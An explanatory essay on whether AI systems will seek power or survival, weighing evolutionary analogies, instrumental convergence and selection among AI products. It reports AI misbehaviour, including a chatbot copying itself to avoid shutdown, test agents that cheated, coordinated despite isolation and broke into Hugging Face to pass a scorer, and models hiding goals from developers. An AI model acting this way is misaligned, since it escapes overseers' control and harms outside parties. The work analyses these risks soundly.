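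The *persona selection model*, proposed by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, offers a possible explanation. In this view, a language model learns to simulate characters during pretraining. People who talk to a chatbot are talking to one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Later training refines this character. A model that learns to cheat may therefore become more like the kind of character who cheats, and such a character might do other bad things too.

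The explanation fits a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that they want the bad behaviour on this occasion. Breaking a rule at the rule-maker's request doesn't show bad character, and the behaviour then seems less likely to spread to other situations. A theory based only on which actions get rewarded would struggle to explain this, because the model does the same thing and earns the same reward with or without the instruction.

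If the persona model is right, a chatbot's motives would come mainly from the people and fictional characters in its training text, and rewards would select among them. This is very different from how our ancestors acquired a liking for sugar, because a motive that raised the reward would not have to develop from nothing.

Anthropic is less sure how complete this picture is. Later training might also give models goals beyond producing plausible text, or an agency that does not belong to any simulated character. Pretraining teaches models to simulate characters, so longer and more intensive later training might make them less like characters. Such training increased substantially in 2025, and Anthropic expected it to keep growing. The evidence from today's chatbots may therefore become less relevant to the systems that people worry about most.

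Good behaviour in tests won't settle what motives training has given a model. *From personas to intentions* warns that training could improve a model's performance on safety evaluations while leaving unwanted motivations unchanged. A model that cares about users and one that cares about passing evaluations would give the same answers during an evaluation. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where the two motives lead to different behaviour, or a way to read motives from the network itself. Moving the cheese to a different corner of the maze was enough to test the mouse, because the mouse didn't know it was being tested.

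### Can differ, or will differ?

People who defend the comparison with evolution often disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that the goals of a mind produced by selection *can* differ from the criterion used to select it, while others conclude that they *will* differ, and by enough to be disastrous.

The first claim holds despite every objection above, because it doesn't require selection and training to work the same way. A score depends on behaviour, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. Humans illustrate this well, but the mouse in the maze is a better example because gradient descent produced it.

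Evolution is much weaker support for the second claim. It provides only one case of a general intelligence, and we can't infer much from one case about how often something happens. Even if only a tenth of such processes produced mismatches on this scale, we would have a 10 percent chance of finding one in the first process we looked at. Evolution also lacked nearly everything developers rely on, including a trainer who could notice the problem.

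The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* has another argument for the second claim. Suppose humanity survives only if we specify 100 bits of information about an AI's goals. If the goals were otherwise random, the chance of getting every bit right would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million trillion trillion. The pessimist thinks training might supply a few of those bits, but nowhere near enough. The optimist doubts that the target is so small. If an approximation of human values would still lead to a good future, training might not need to be nearly so precise. The calculation also doesn't show how many bits training supplies, which is the main point in dispute. A network that produces fluent English has already absorbed far more than 100 bits about what people say and like.

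Even a small mismatch could matter more as a system becomes more capable. People have always feared disease, but only recently became able to act on that fear by eradicating smallpox. Similarly, a model with a slightly wrong goal might behave well until it could do something it hadn't been trained to do or avoid. Critics reply that our ancestors would have welcomed the end of smallpox, so an old desire can lead to new behaviour that people who held it earlier would have approved of. Whether new abilities lead to something good depends on how close the original goal was to the intended one, and we can't learn that about a machine by studying evolution.

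The second claim may still be true. Emergent misalignment and the difficulty of testing motives are reasons from AI itself to take it seriously. But the argument for it should rest on what training does to networks, because the history of our own species isn't enough to support it.

Neither claim covers what a machine would want instead. A model that gets approval for flattering people will tend to become a flatterer, but a tendency to flatter is not a wish to spread, just as a taste for sugar is not. For training to create a drive to expand in the same way, it would have to reward the model for gaining territory, resources or copies of itself, or for something closely connected with them.

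## Whether an AI without an evolutionary past would seek to expand

An AI that never evolved might still seek resources because they help with some unrelated task, or it might pick up human ambitions and fears from the writing it learned from. Some critics of AI pessimism think a machine would have no reason to want power, because it never went through the competition that gave humans their appetite for it.

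### No evolution, no dominance

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the critics' argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates for whom intelligence was key to social rank. Intelligence, they argue, is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws. It helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them, so it doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of these systems "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

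Zador and LeCun use Asian elephants to argue that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes are highly intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

Heylighen adds that selection built animals to seek food and energy because they need a constant supply to stay alive. An AI system needs electricity, but the staff and equipment of a data centre provide it. If the power failed, Heylighen says, the system would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. He also expects AI systems to be submissive and inclined to flatter, because people select them for usefulness.

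The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar point about farm animals in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). He notes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding for docility, because domestication never fully erased the instincts of their wild ancestors. An AI has no wild ancestors, and Boudry suggests that developers might aim for something like the clever, talkative cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten and comes to the table to recommend cuts of its own body to the diners.

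These are good reasons not to assume that a machine would share our ambitions. They don't show that it would lack them, because natural selection may not be the only source of such behaviour. Selection produced flight in birds, but people also build aeroplanes because flight is useful to them. An AI might likewise gain resources if doing so is useful for the work people give it.

Heylighen's example of the power failure also depends on what work the AI does. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has no reason to restore its own power. But companies increasingly use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent whose job was to keep a website running would treat a failing server as a problem to solve, even if the agent itself ran on that server.

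### Resources as a means to other ends

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain things help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information, self-improvement and keeping options open. Another is preventing changes to one's goals. An agent that wants more paperclips will resist anyone who tries to make it want fewer, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

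The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot sent to fetch coffee. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", the robot has a reason to stay switched on even though nobody gave it a fear of death. It would have no drive to survive for its own sake, much less to expand, because its goal is to fetch the coffee. Similarly, Shulman's Eudaimonians race across the universe for the sake of the lives they will create later.

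How much an agent acquires for such reasons depends on its goal. Suppose an AI agent controls one paperclip machine, which has a 1 percent chance of breaking down before Friday. The agent can double the number of machines it controls by taking over others without permission, as often as it likes, but each attempt carries a 0.5 percent chance that someone notices and shuts everything down. One such agent has a bounded goal, to fill a single order by Friday, which any one working machine can do. Another has an open-ended goal, to make as many paperclips as possible.

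| Takeovers attempted | Machines, if nobody notices | Chance of filling the order | Expected output (one working machine makes 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.5% | 1.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 99.0% | 3.92 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 95.1% | 964 |

The agent with the bounded goal does best by attempting one takeover, which gives it a spare machine. After that, the risk of discovery outweighs the benefit. The agent with the open-ended goal almost doubles its expected output with each attempt, so it has no reason to stop while there are machines left to take.

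A bounded goal limits acquisition but doesn't rule it out, since the first agent still took a machine that wasn't its own. It stopped there because taking more risked discovery. If takeovers carried no risk, going from two machines to four would raise its chance of success from 99.99 percent to 99.999999 percent, and an agent that cared only about the order would take them. A human manager wouldn't bother, because they care about other things too.

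It also matters whether the goal restricts the means the agent may use. If its goal were to fill the order using only the machines its owner had assigned to it, a stolen machine would not help it achieve that goal. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects similarly to instrumental convergence, arguing that the thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism, whereas a properly designed system has goals that are conditional and under outside control.

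Such goals are certainly possible, but it is difficult to ensure that an agent is "properly designed" to have them. Like the mouse that learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, an agent might learn only to fill orders, and its developers might not notice until it had a chance to take another machine.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published one of the best-known attempts in 2021. As Tarsney describes their setting, an agent moves endlessly through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. To make claims about "most" goals, Turner and colleagues consider what happens when the same rewards are rearranged among the states.

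A small invented example shows how this kind of reasoning works. An agent must choose between a path that ends in shutdown and one that leads to a choice of three activities. The four outcomes have different rewards, and every arrangement of those rewards is equally likely. In three quarters of the arrangements, the highest reward falls on one of the activities, so three quarters of such agents will avoid shutdown. With 999 activities, 99.9 percent would avoid it.

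These agents avoid shutdown, without any fear of death, because shutdown is only one outcome among many, and a randomly chosen goal will usually favour one of the others. But we can infer little from this result about a system whose developers have trained it to accept shutdown, because they haven't chosen its goal at random.

Tarsney's version drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards as it goes along. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. If L(A) is the set of lotteries available from position A, then A gives more power than B when

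L(B) ⊂ L(A)

From A, the agent could achieve everything it could achieve from B, and something else as well.

The agent always follows the plan with the highest expected value. Its goals are random in that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values and any set of goals is possible, but it always prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent will choose A with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

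Survival fits this definition fairly well. A destroyed agent can do nothing, but an agent that survives could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Information fits too, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it.

The definition covers few real choices, however, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that, when there are more than two outcomes, no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents would choose in every case. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving one sixth for each of the others.

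An "easy to please" agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should take the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, rather than the second, where its chance is five sixths. A "hard to please" agent that values only one outcome should take the second position, where its chance is one in two rather than one in three. We can't say which position an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

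Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "a non-trivial grain of truth" but may not help much with prediction. The claim is most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of trying were very large. The claim is much less useful for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power often means giving up a quiet private life.

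An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict comes when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Other philosophers are more sceptical. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is among them, and Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney's results partly address this doubt because they don't depend on any assumption about rewards over time. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, which is the main obstacle to using his results as a forecast. Training on human text and human approval makes some goals far more likely than others.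 It might produce a strong aversion to seizing power, or it might reward behaviour that leads to seizing power.

### The objection from the limits of computation

Heylighen objects that no machine could work out the plans that instrumental convergence requires, because there are too many possibilities for any computer to examine. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

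A goal such as "eliminate all obstacles" is even harder to achieve. A paperclip factory might face rust, termites, earthquakes, sunspots and nesting birds, and each remedy can create new problems. For example, metal beams keep out termites but rust. Heylighen concludes that goals like power and the removal of obstacles are too open-ended for any agent, however intelligent, to achieve.

An agent can acquire resources with a plan that is merely good enough, even if, as seems likely, no agent could find the best possible one. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Limited foresight also makes resources more attractive, because a reserve of money or computing power is useful against problems that nobody has foreseen. Many people save money because they can't predict every misfortune.

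Heylighen argues that any intelligent system needs a way to ignore hopeless options. He thinks language models do this by choosing steps that seem plausible in light of human writing, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. By his reasoning, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

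That argument is persuasive about human flesh but less so about ordinary misconduct. Borrowing a machine without asking and hiding a mistake are familiar ways for people to get a job done. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious transgressions with guardrails, so he doesn't rely on plausibility alone.

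A system can also learn what to ignore without absorbing human values. Programs that learn chess only by playing against themselves learn to ignore bad moves because those moves lose. When developers reward a language model for completing tasks, it may likewise learn to favour steps that succeed, whether or not a decent person would take them.

### What models learn from evolved writers

A language model has no evolved ancestors, but it learns from text written by people who do. The cattle in Boudry's example kept some wild instincts because their breeders started with wild animals. A chatbot's developers likewise start with a model that imitates human writing, so the chatbot might express a fear of death or a love of power without having competed for anything.

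Heylighen finds it mostly reassuring that models learn from human text, because authors tend to write what their readers find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. But people also write about conquerors, embezzlers and computers that refuse to die. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, recalls the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which begs and bargains as an astronaut disconnects it. Boudry leaves open whether HAL wants to live or only convincingly acts as if it does. A model that has learned from many such stories might act the same way in a similar situation.

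An AI trained to imitate people would probably pick up a fear of death more readily than a drive to expand. Most people want to go on living and often write about it, but far fewer want ever more territory or as many descendants as possible. A model that reproduced typical human motives would mostly reproduce the proxy motives evolution gave us, although it could still play an emperor if the context called for one.

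The same uncertainty about performance affects tests of self-preservation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company no longer wanted to pursue this goal and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The chatbot was also told how it might copy itself onto a new server.

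Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded, "They want to survive like we do." He told Quanta that he based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the company's report on the model. When the magazine asked whether he thought Claude had a survival instinct, he talked about subgoals that any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognize.

That answer is the instrumental argument again, and it doesn't support the words "like we do". Most people fear death whether or not their survival would help with some project. A chatbot that copied itself to keep promoting renewable energy would be more like the robot fetching coffee. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot did what its instructions implied. It had been told to put one goal above everything else, and it had just learned of a way to keep pursuing that goal.

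To separate these explanations, researchers could change one part of the scene at a time and see whether the model still tries to copy itself. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why the model copied itself | No "at all costs" and no hint about copying | Its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | The same facts appear in a dull technical log |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows forceful instructions | No | No | Yes |
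| It reasons that survival serves its goal | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| It plays the part of an AI in a story | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| It wants to survive for its own sake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row describes a survival instinct. Even a survival instinct would not be a drive to expand, because one copy on a safe server is enough for survival. A model that kept making copies after it was safe would be better evidence of such a drive.

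Which explanation is right matters less for the immediate harm, since a model that copies itself while playing a role has still made a copy. But it matters a great deal for prevention, because clearer instructions would help if the first explanation is right and do little if the last one is.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

More recently, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge.

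The podcast host Robert Wiblin explains the motive without assuming that an AI loves power. Developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given or, more precisely, about convincing people that they have solved them. He quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. For a model with that disposition, extra computing power would be another way to get a result.

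In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the incident as a sign of how aggressively advanced agents may pursue the objectives people assign them.

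METR published a fuller account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

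This resembles the paperclip agent with the bounded goal, except that the agent's only machine is broken. If the agent cannot fill the order by permitted means, almost any takeover looks better than none. OpenAI's agents had the limited aim of passing a task. They gained allies, information and access to another company's systems because these seemed useful for that aim. METR's explanation doesn't depend on the agents wanting power for its own sake.

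The incident is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's expectation that a language model will not take unethical steps because such steps are improbable in human writing. METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. Heylighen's expectation was about language models as developers build them, which includes training beyond the initial learning from text, so the conflict remains even if that later training caused the behavior.

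Zador and LeCun's argument fares better, because the agents showed no clear sign of an instinct to dominate and were pursuing a goal that people had set. But Zador and LeCun also expected robots to "remain under our command", and pursuing their assigned goal led these agents to do things that nobody had authorized.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. We would not expect this from agents that cared only about their own success. But certain agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose, which may be a simpler explanation in some cases.

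METR's interpretation of the motive is tentative. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their data left out a small part of the activity. To analyse more than a thousand very long records, they had to rely heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that caused its behaviour.

The incident does not show whether the agents would have stopped once they had passed their tasks. The activity died down after many of their runs ended. The group had grown from one agent to about 1,200 in five days because OpenAI kept launching new agents, many of which found the others and joined in, not because the agents had multiplied.

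## Selection among AI systems that are copied and replaced

Besides deciding how many agents to launch, AI companies decide which models to sell, build on and retire. If the systems differ and new ones resemble those that people kept, these decisions amount to selection, whatever each system learned in training. A trait can then spread even if no developer chose it and no AI system wants to spread.

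### What counts as a copy

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Companies build many systems with different abilities and goals. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code and training data and imitate successful rivals. Users adopt some systems far more widely than others.

Hendrycks compares this with the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites failed to work properly in it. Microsoft now concentrates on a browser that uses the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a rival's product.

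An animal population divides fairly neatly into individuals, but people can copy several parts of an AI system separately.

| | What a copy keeps | How copies come to differ | Who decides which ones last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The parameters | Further training, or merging with another model | The developer, and anyone else who can download it |
| Prompt (a model's standing instructions) | The wording | People or programs rewrite it | Whoever compares the results |
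| Agent | A model with its prompt, tools and memory | The agent changes its own notes and tools as it works | The people or programs that start new agents |
| Product | The design and habits of a whole service | Updates, and imitation of rivals | Customers, the company and regulators |

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for example, the researchers evolved prompts for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

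It may also be unclear what counts as an individual, because a popular model can run as thousands of instances at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that these instances share parameters and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all.

Suppose a bold model takes risks that increase its business by 20 percent in a normal quarter but carry a 10 percent chance each quarter of a failure that ends its use. A careful model grows by 5 percent every quarter. If the bold model's copies fail independently, it loses a tenth of them each quarter but still grows by 8 percent on average, so it overtakes the careful model. If one failure makes customers abandon every copy, the bold model has only a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 quarters. Selection would then favour caution in the long run, though the bold model might lead the market for years first.

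### Would competition breed selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that commercial and military competition may make natural selection the main influence on AI.

He imagines companies giving their agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes that limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents can do everything law-abiding agents can do, and occasionally something more profitable, so they tend to win. When months pass without an obvious error, companies cut back on human checks to save money. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less.

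In a market where AI systems are copied and replaced, useful systems would spread, but so would systems that only appear useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A system that a business has built into its daily operations would outlast one that the business can easily switch off. A system that gains money or influence can do more for its owner, who will then rely on it more.

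Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's propagation at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job often behaves selfishly in this sense. The definition also covers a combine harvester, which replaces farm workers but doesn't seek power, so we can accept that selfish AI will spread without expecting it to seek power. His more alarming predictions, such as agents that manipulate their overseers to avoid deactivation, need separate evidence that those traits would help a system spread.

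Hendrycks's historical evidence is mostly about transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect much more easily than the trained networks that replaced such programs. Developers and buyers have evidently been willing to give up transparency for ability. They may be much less willing to accept disobedience, which most buyers would consider a defect.

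An AI agent with weaker limits has more options, but if it breaks the law, it can bring its owner fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Its extra options are therefore an advantage only where enforcement is weak. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass very quickly, perhaps several within minutes. That is plausible for prompts and small programs, but a large model currently takes far longer to train.

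### Dogs, foxes and foresight

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. In the broader sense, selection is any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dogs meet these conditions as fully as wolves do, because the conditions cover any process in which heritable differences affect reproduction, including breeding by people. The tendency to produce selfish creatures comes from the narrower sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

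Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is copying accuracy, which is high but not perfect in the most Darwinian processes. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one lasting error per ten billion base pairs of DNA, and those errors still supply mutations. It is unclear whether copying errors would supply any useful variation among AI systems.

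Another dimension is the pattern of inheritance. Animals mostly inherit their traits from one or two parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from many sources, so the lines of descent mix. Evolution also proceeds mostly by small changes, whereas engineers can replace a whole design. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially which variants survive.

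These differences make AI systems less likely to evolve complex adaptations that nobody designed, but a single profitable trait can still spread. The mixing of AI lineages may even help it spread, since a habit that keeps customers loyal can pass from one company's product to all its rivals' products.

Animal breeders can select for the opposite of selfishness. In the best-known demonstration, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. The founding foxes came from fur farms, not the wild. His team tested how each young fox reacted to people, and usually let only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females breed. The tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked their handlers, made up 18 percent of the pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and at least 70 percent after about forty years. The team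 also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems are similarly domesticated, because people control their reproduction. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. If developers weed out systems that deceive or disobey, deception and disobedience will be disadvantages. They don't claim that this makes AI safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

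The fox experiment worked because the test measured what the team wanted, and no pup could have figured out that acting friendly would get it chosen. An advanced AI might understand the test and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But an AI might hide any goal that its developers would change, such as making paperclips, for the instrumental reasons in the previous section. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic in ways that don't involve natural selection. Their reply therefore weakens Hendrycks's argument much more than it weakens the case for worrying about deception.

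They also deny that competition necessarily makes products more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power have become safer, partly because regulators demanded it, as did customers in aviation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is public, and every passenger wants to avoid one. Customers put much less pressure on companies to fix a defect they don't notice or one they enjoy.

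### A trait nobody asked for

In an invented example, many companies offer assistants that run on the same model with different prompts. In assistants with 1 percent of the users, an accident of wording makes the assistant sound a little hurt when someone mentions trying another one. Users find this touching. Each month 20 percent of the users of ordinary assistants switch, but only 10 percent of the users of clingy ones do. People who switch choose among all the assistants in proportion to their popularity. If p is the share of users with a clingy assistant, it changes each month by

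Δp = (0.20 − 0.10) × p(1 − p)

Half of all users have a clingy assistant after about four years, and 90 percent do before the end of the sixth year. This happens even though no user asked for an assistant that is hard to leave and no company designed one.

Suppose the companies start finding and correcting some of the clingy assistants each month. If they correct more than about 9 percent a month, the trait dies out. If they correct 5 percent, it levels off at about 47 percent of users. But if users like a subtler version of the trait just as much, and the companies' test never detects it, that version will eventually replace all the others.

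Selection among AI systems resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares AI systems that people select for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies design to be addictive. He says the harm is real but comes from human intentions, such as making a profit, not from blind evolution.

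That comparison fits a company that deliberately makes its assistant clingy. It fits the invented example less well, because the companies there control every copy and still get something they didn't intend. However, users' liking for a hurt tone of voice does not select for assistants that break into other computers. Boudry is right that selection by users spreads the traits users respond to, which need not include dominance.

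In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth with deceptive markings has no intentions either, but its genes become more common if the markings fool predators. He says a language model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives people once it is in use.

The clingy assistants are a counterexample to that last claim. They keep more users by appearing hurt, so their wording becomes more common. This selection works through people's choices, but it could still produce deception like the moth's.

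### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that people might lose control of how AI systems reproduce. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

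Boudry describes one example of an ecosystem, Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Programs there have evolved into parasites, and into parasites of those parasites. They had a tendency to expand but no drive to do so, and they ran safely inside the simulation.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some current methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. The rewriting can make the agents better at coding, and so better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have successors. He seems right about that, since automating the rewriting doesn't change who set the criteria.

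Their strongest objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers select for things like milk or fur colour, which don't affect their control over the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far better than any human without making them harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that can write programs and use the internet has many more ways to escape control if it has a reason to.

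The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and his co-authors think selection among these copies looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and criminals all favour different traits. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders produced dogs and crops. He adds that varied preferences make AI systems less likely to all develop in one direction.

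Users want different things from AI systems, which favours variety in most traits. But any system lasts only if someone decides to keep it, so traits that encourage this, such as clinginess or being hard to replace, could spread among systems that otherwise have little in common.

In July 2026, the journal that had published *Evolvable AI* printed a short commentary by Boudry and a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no such failure, but we would expect ten in a million uses.

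Boudry agrees that breeders will have to rely on outward behaviour, but notes that this was true of all breeding until recently. That is a weak reassurance, because a badly bred dog can't harm many people. Müller and colleagues base their call for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle. Boudry objects to this principle because avoiding a technology can cause harm too. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution.

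Boudry and the *Evolvable AI* team are closer on what to do than their disagreement suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The *Evolvable AI* team goes further in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calling for absolute and complete human control over AI's reproduction, under a central authority. Such control would be very hard to achieve over models that anyone can already download.

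Control might also pass to the AI systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI which planned its own improvements would not undergo blind selection, so it would have no special reason to become selfish. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with two faster processes, one in which systems pass on what they have learned and one in which they also help to choose their own variants. It warns that the faster processes could also lead systems sooner to the behaviours that mistaken criteria reward. If several self-improving systems competed, selection would still act among them, however carefully each one planned, as it does among the colonists in Hanson's model.

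### From one copy to a population

An ecosystem scenario would require AI systems that can copy themselves without help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has divided this task into stages. A model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own parameters, set up the copy on another computer and keep it running. In the institute's tests, published in 2025, leading models could do many of these things separately under controlled conditions, and newer models did better than older ones. The tests did not show that a model could complete the whole process in the real world.

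Müller and colleagues cite other studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think such abilities could lead to an ecosystem.

As with Hanson's colonies, a population of AI systems lasts only if each copy leaves at least one successor on average before someone shuts it down. Suppose each copy makes three attempts to set up another, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. A copy then leaves 0.6 successors on average, and the line dies out. If the chance rises to 40 percent, the average is 1.2, and the line can keep growing. A moderate improvement in the models or lapse in security could therefore let copies spread where earlier outbreaks died out.

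A growing population would still not evolve unless its members differed in heritable ways. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five things:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
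- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some variants do better than others, for instance by winning users or avoiding detection.
- The system can act on the outside world.

Asking whether a model is part of a lineage is more useful than asking only how capable it is, because a very capable model might have no successors, while a much weaker one could have some. Rana and Singh propose that developers record each system's descent and forbid systems from obtaining cloud computing on their own.

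The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a self-sustaining population, because they depended on OpenAI to start each new agent. This counts against a reply from one reader of Boudry's later essay, who said the attack had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI.

AI systems that escaped would start out domesticated. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, says that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, but that many have thrived anyway. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI systems might similarly keep much of the docility that people selected for, at least at first.

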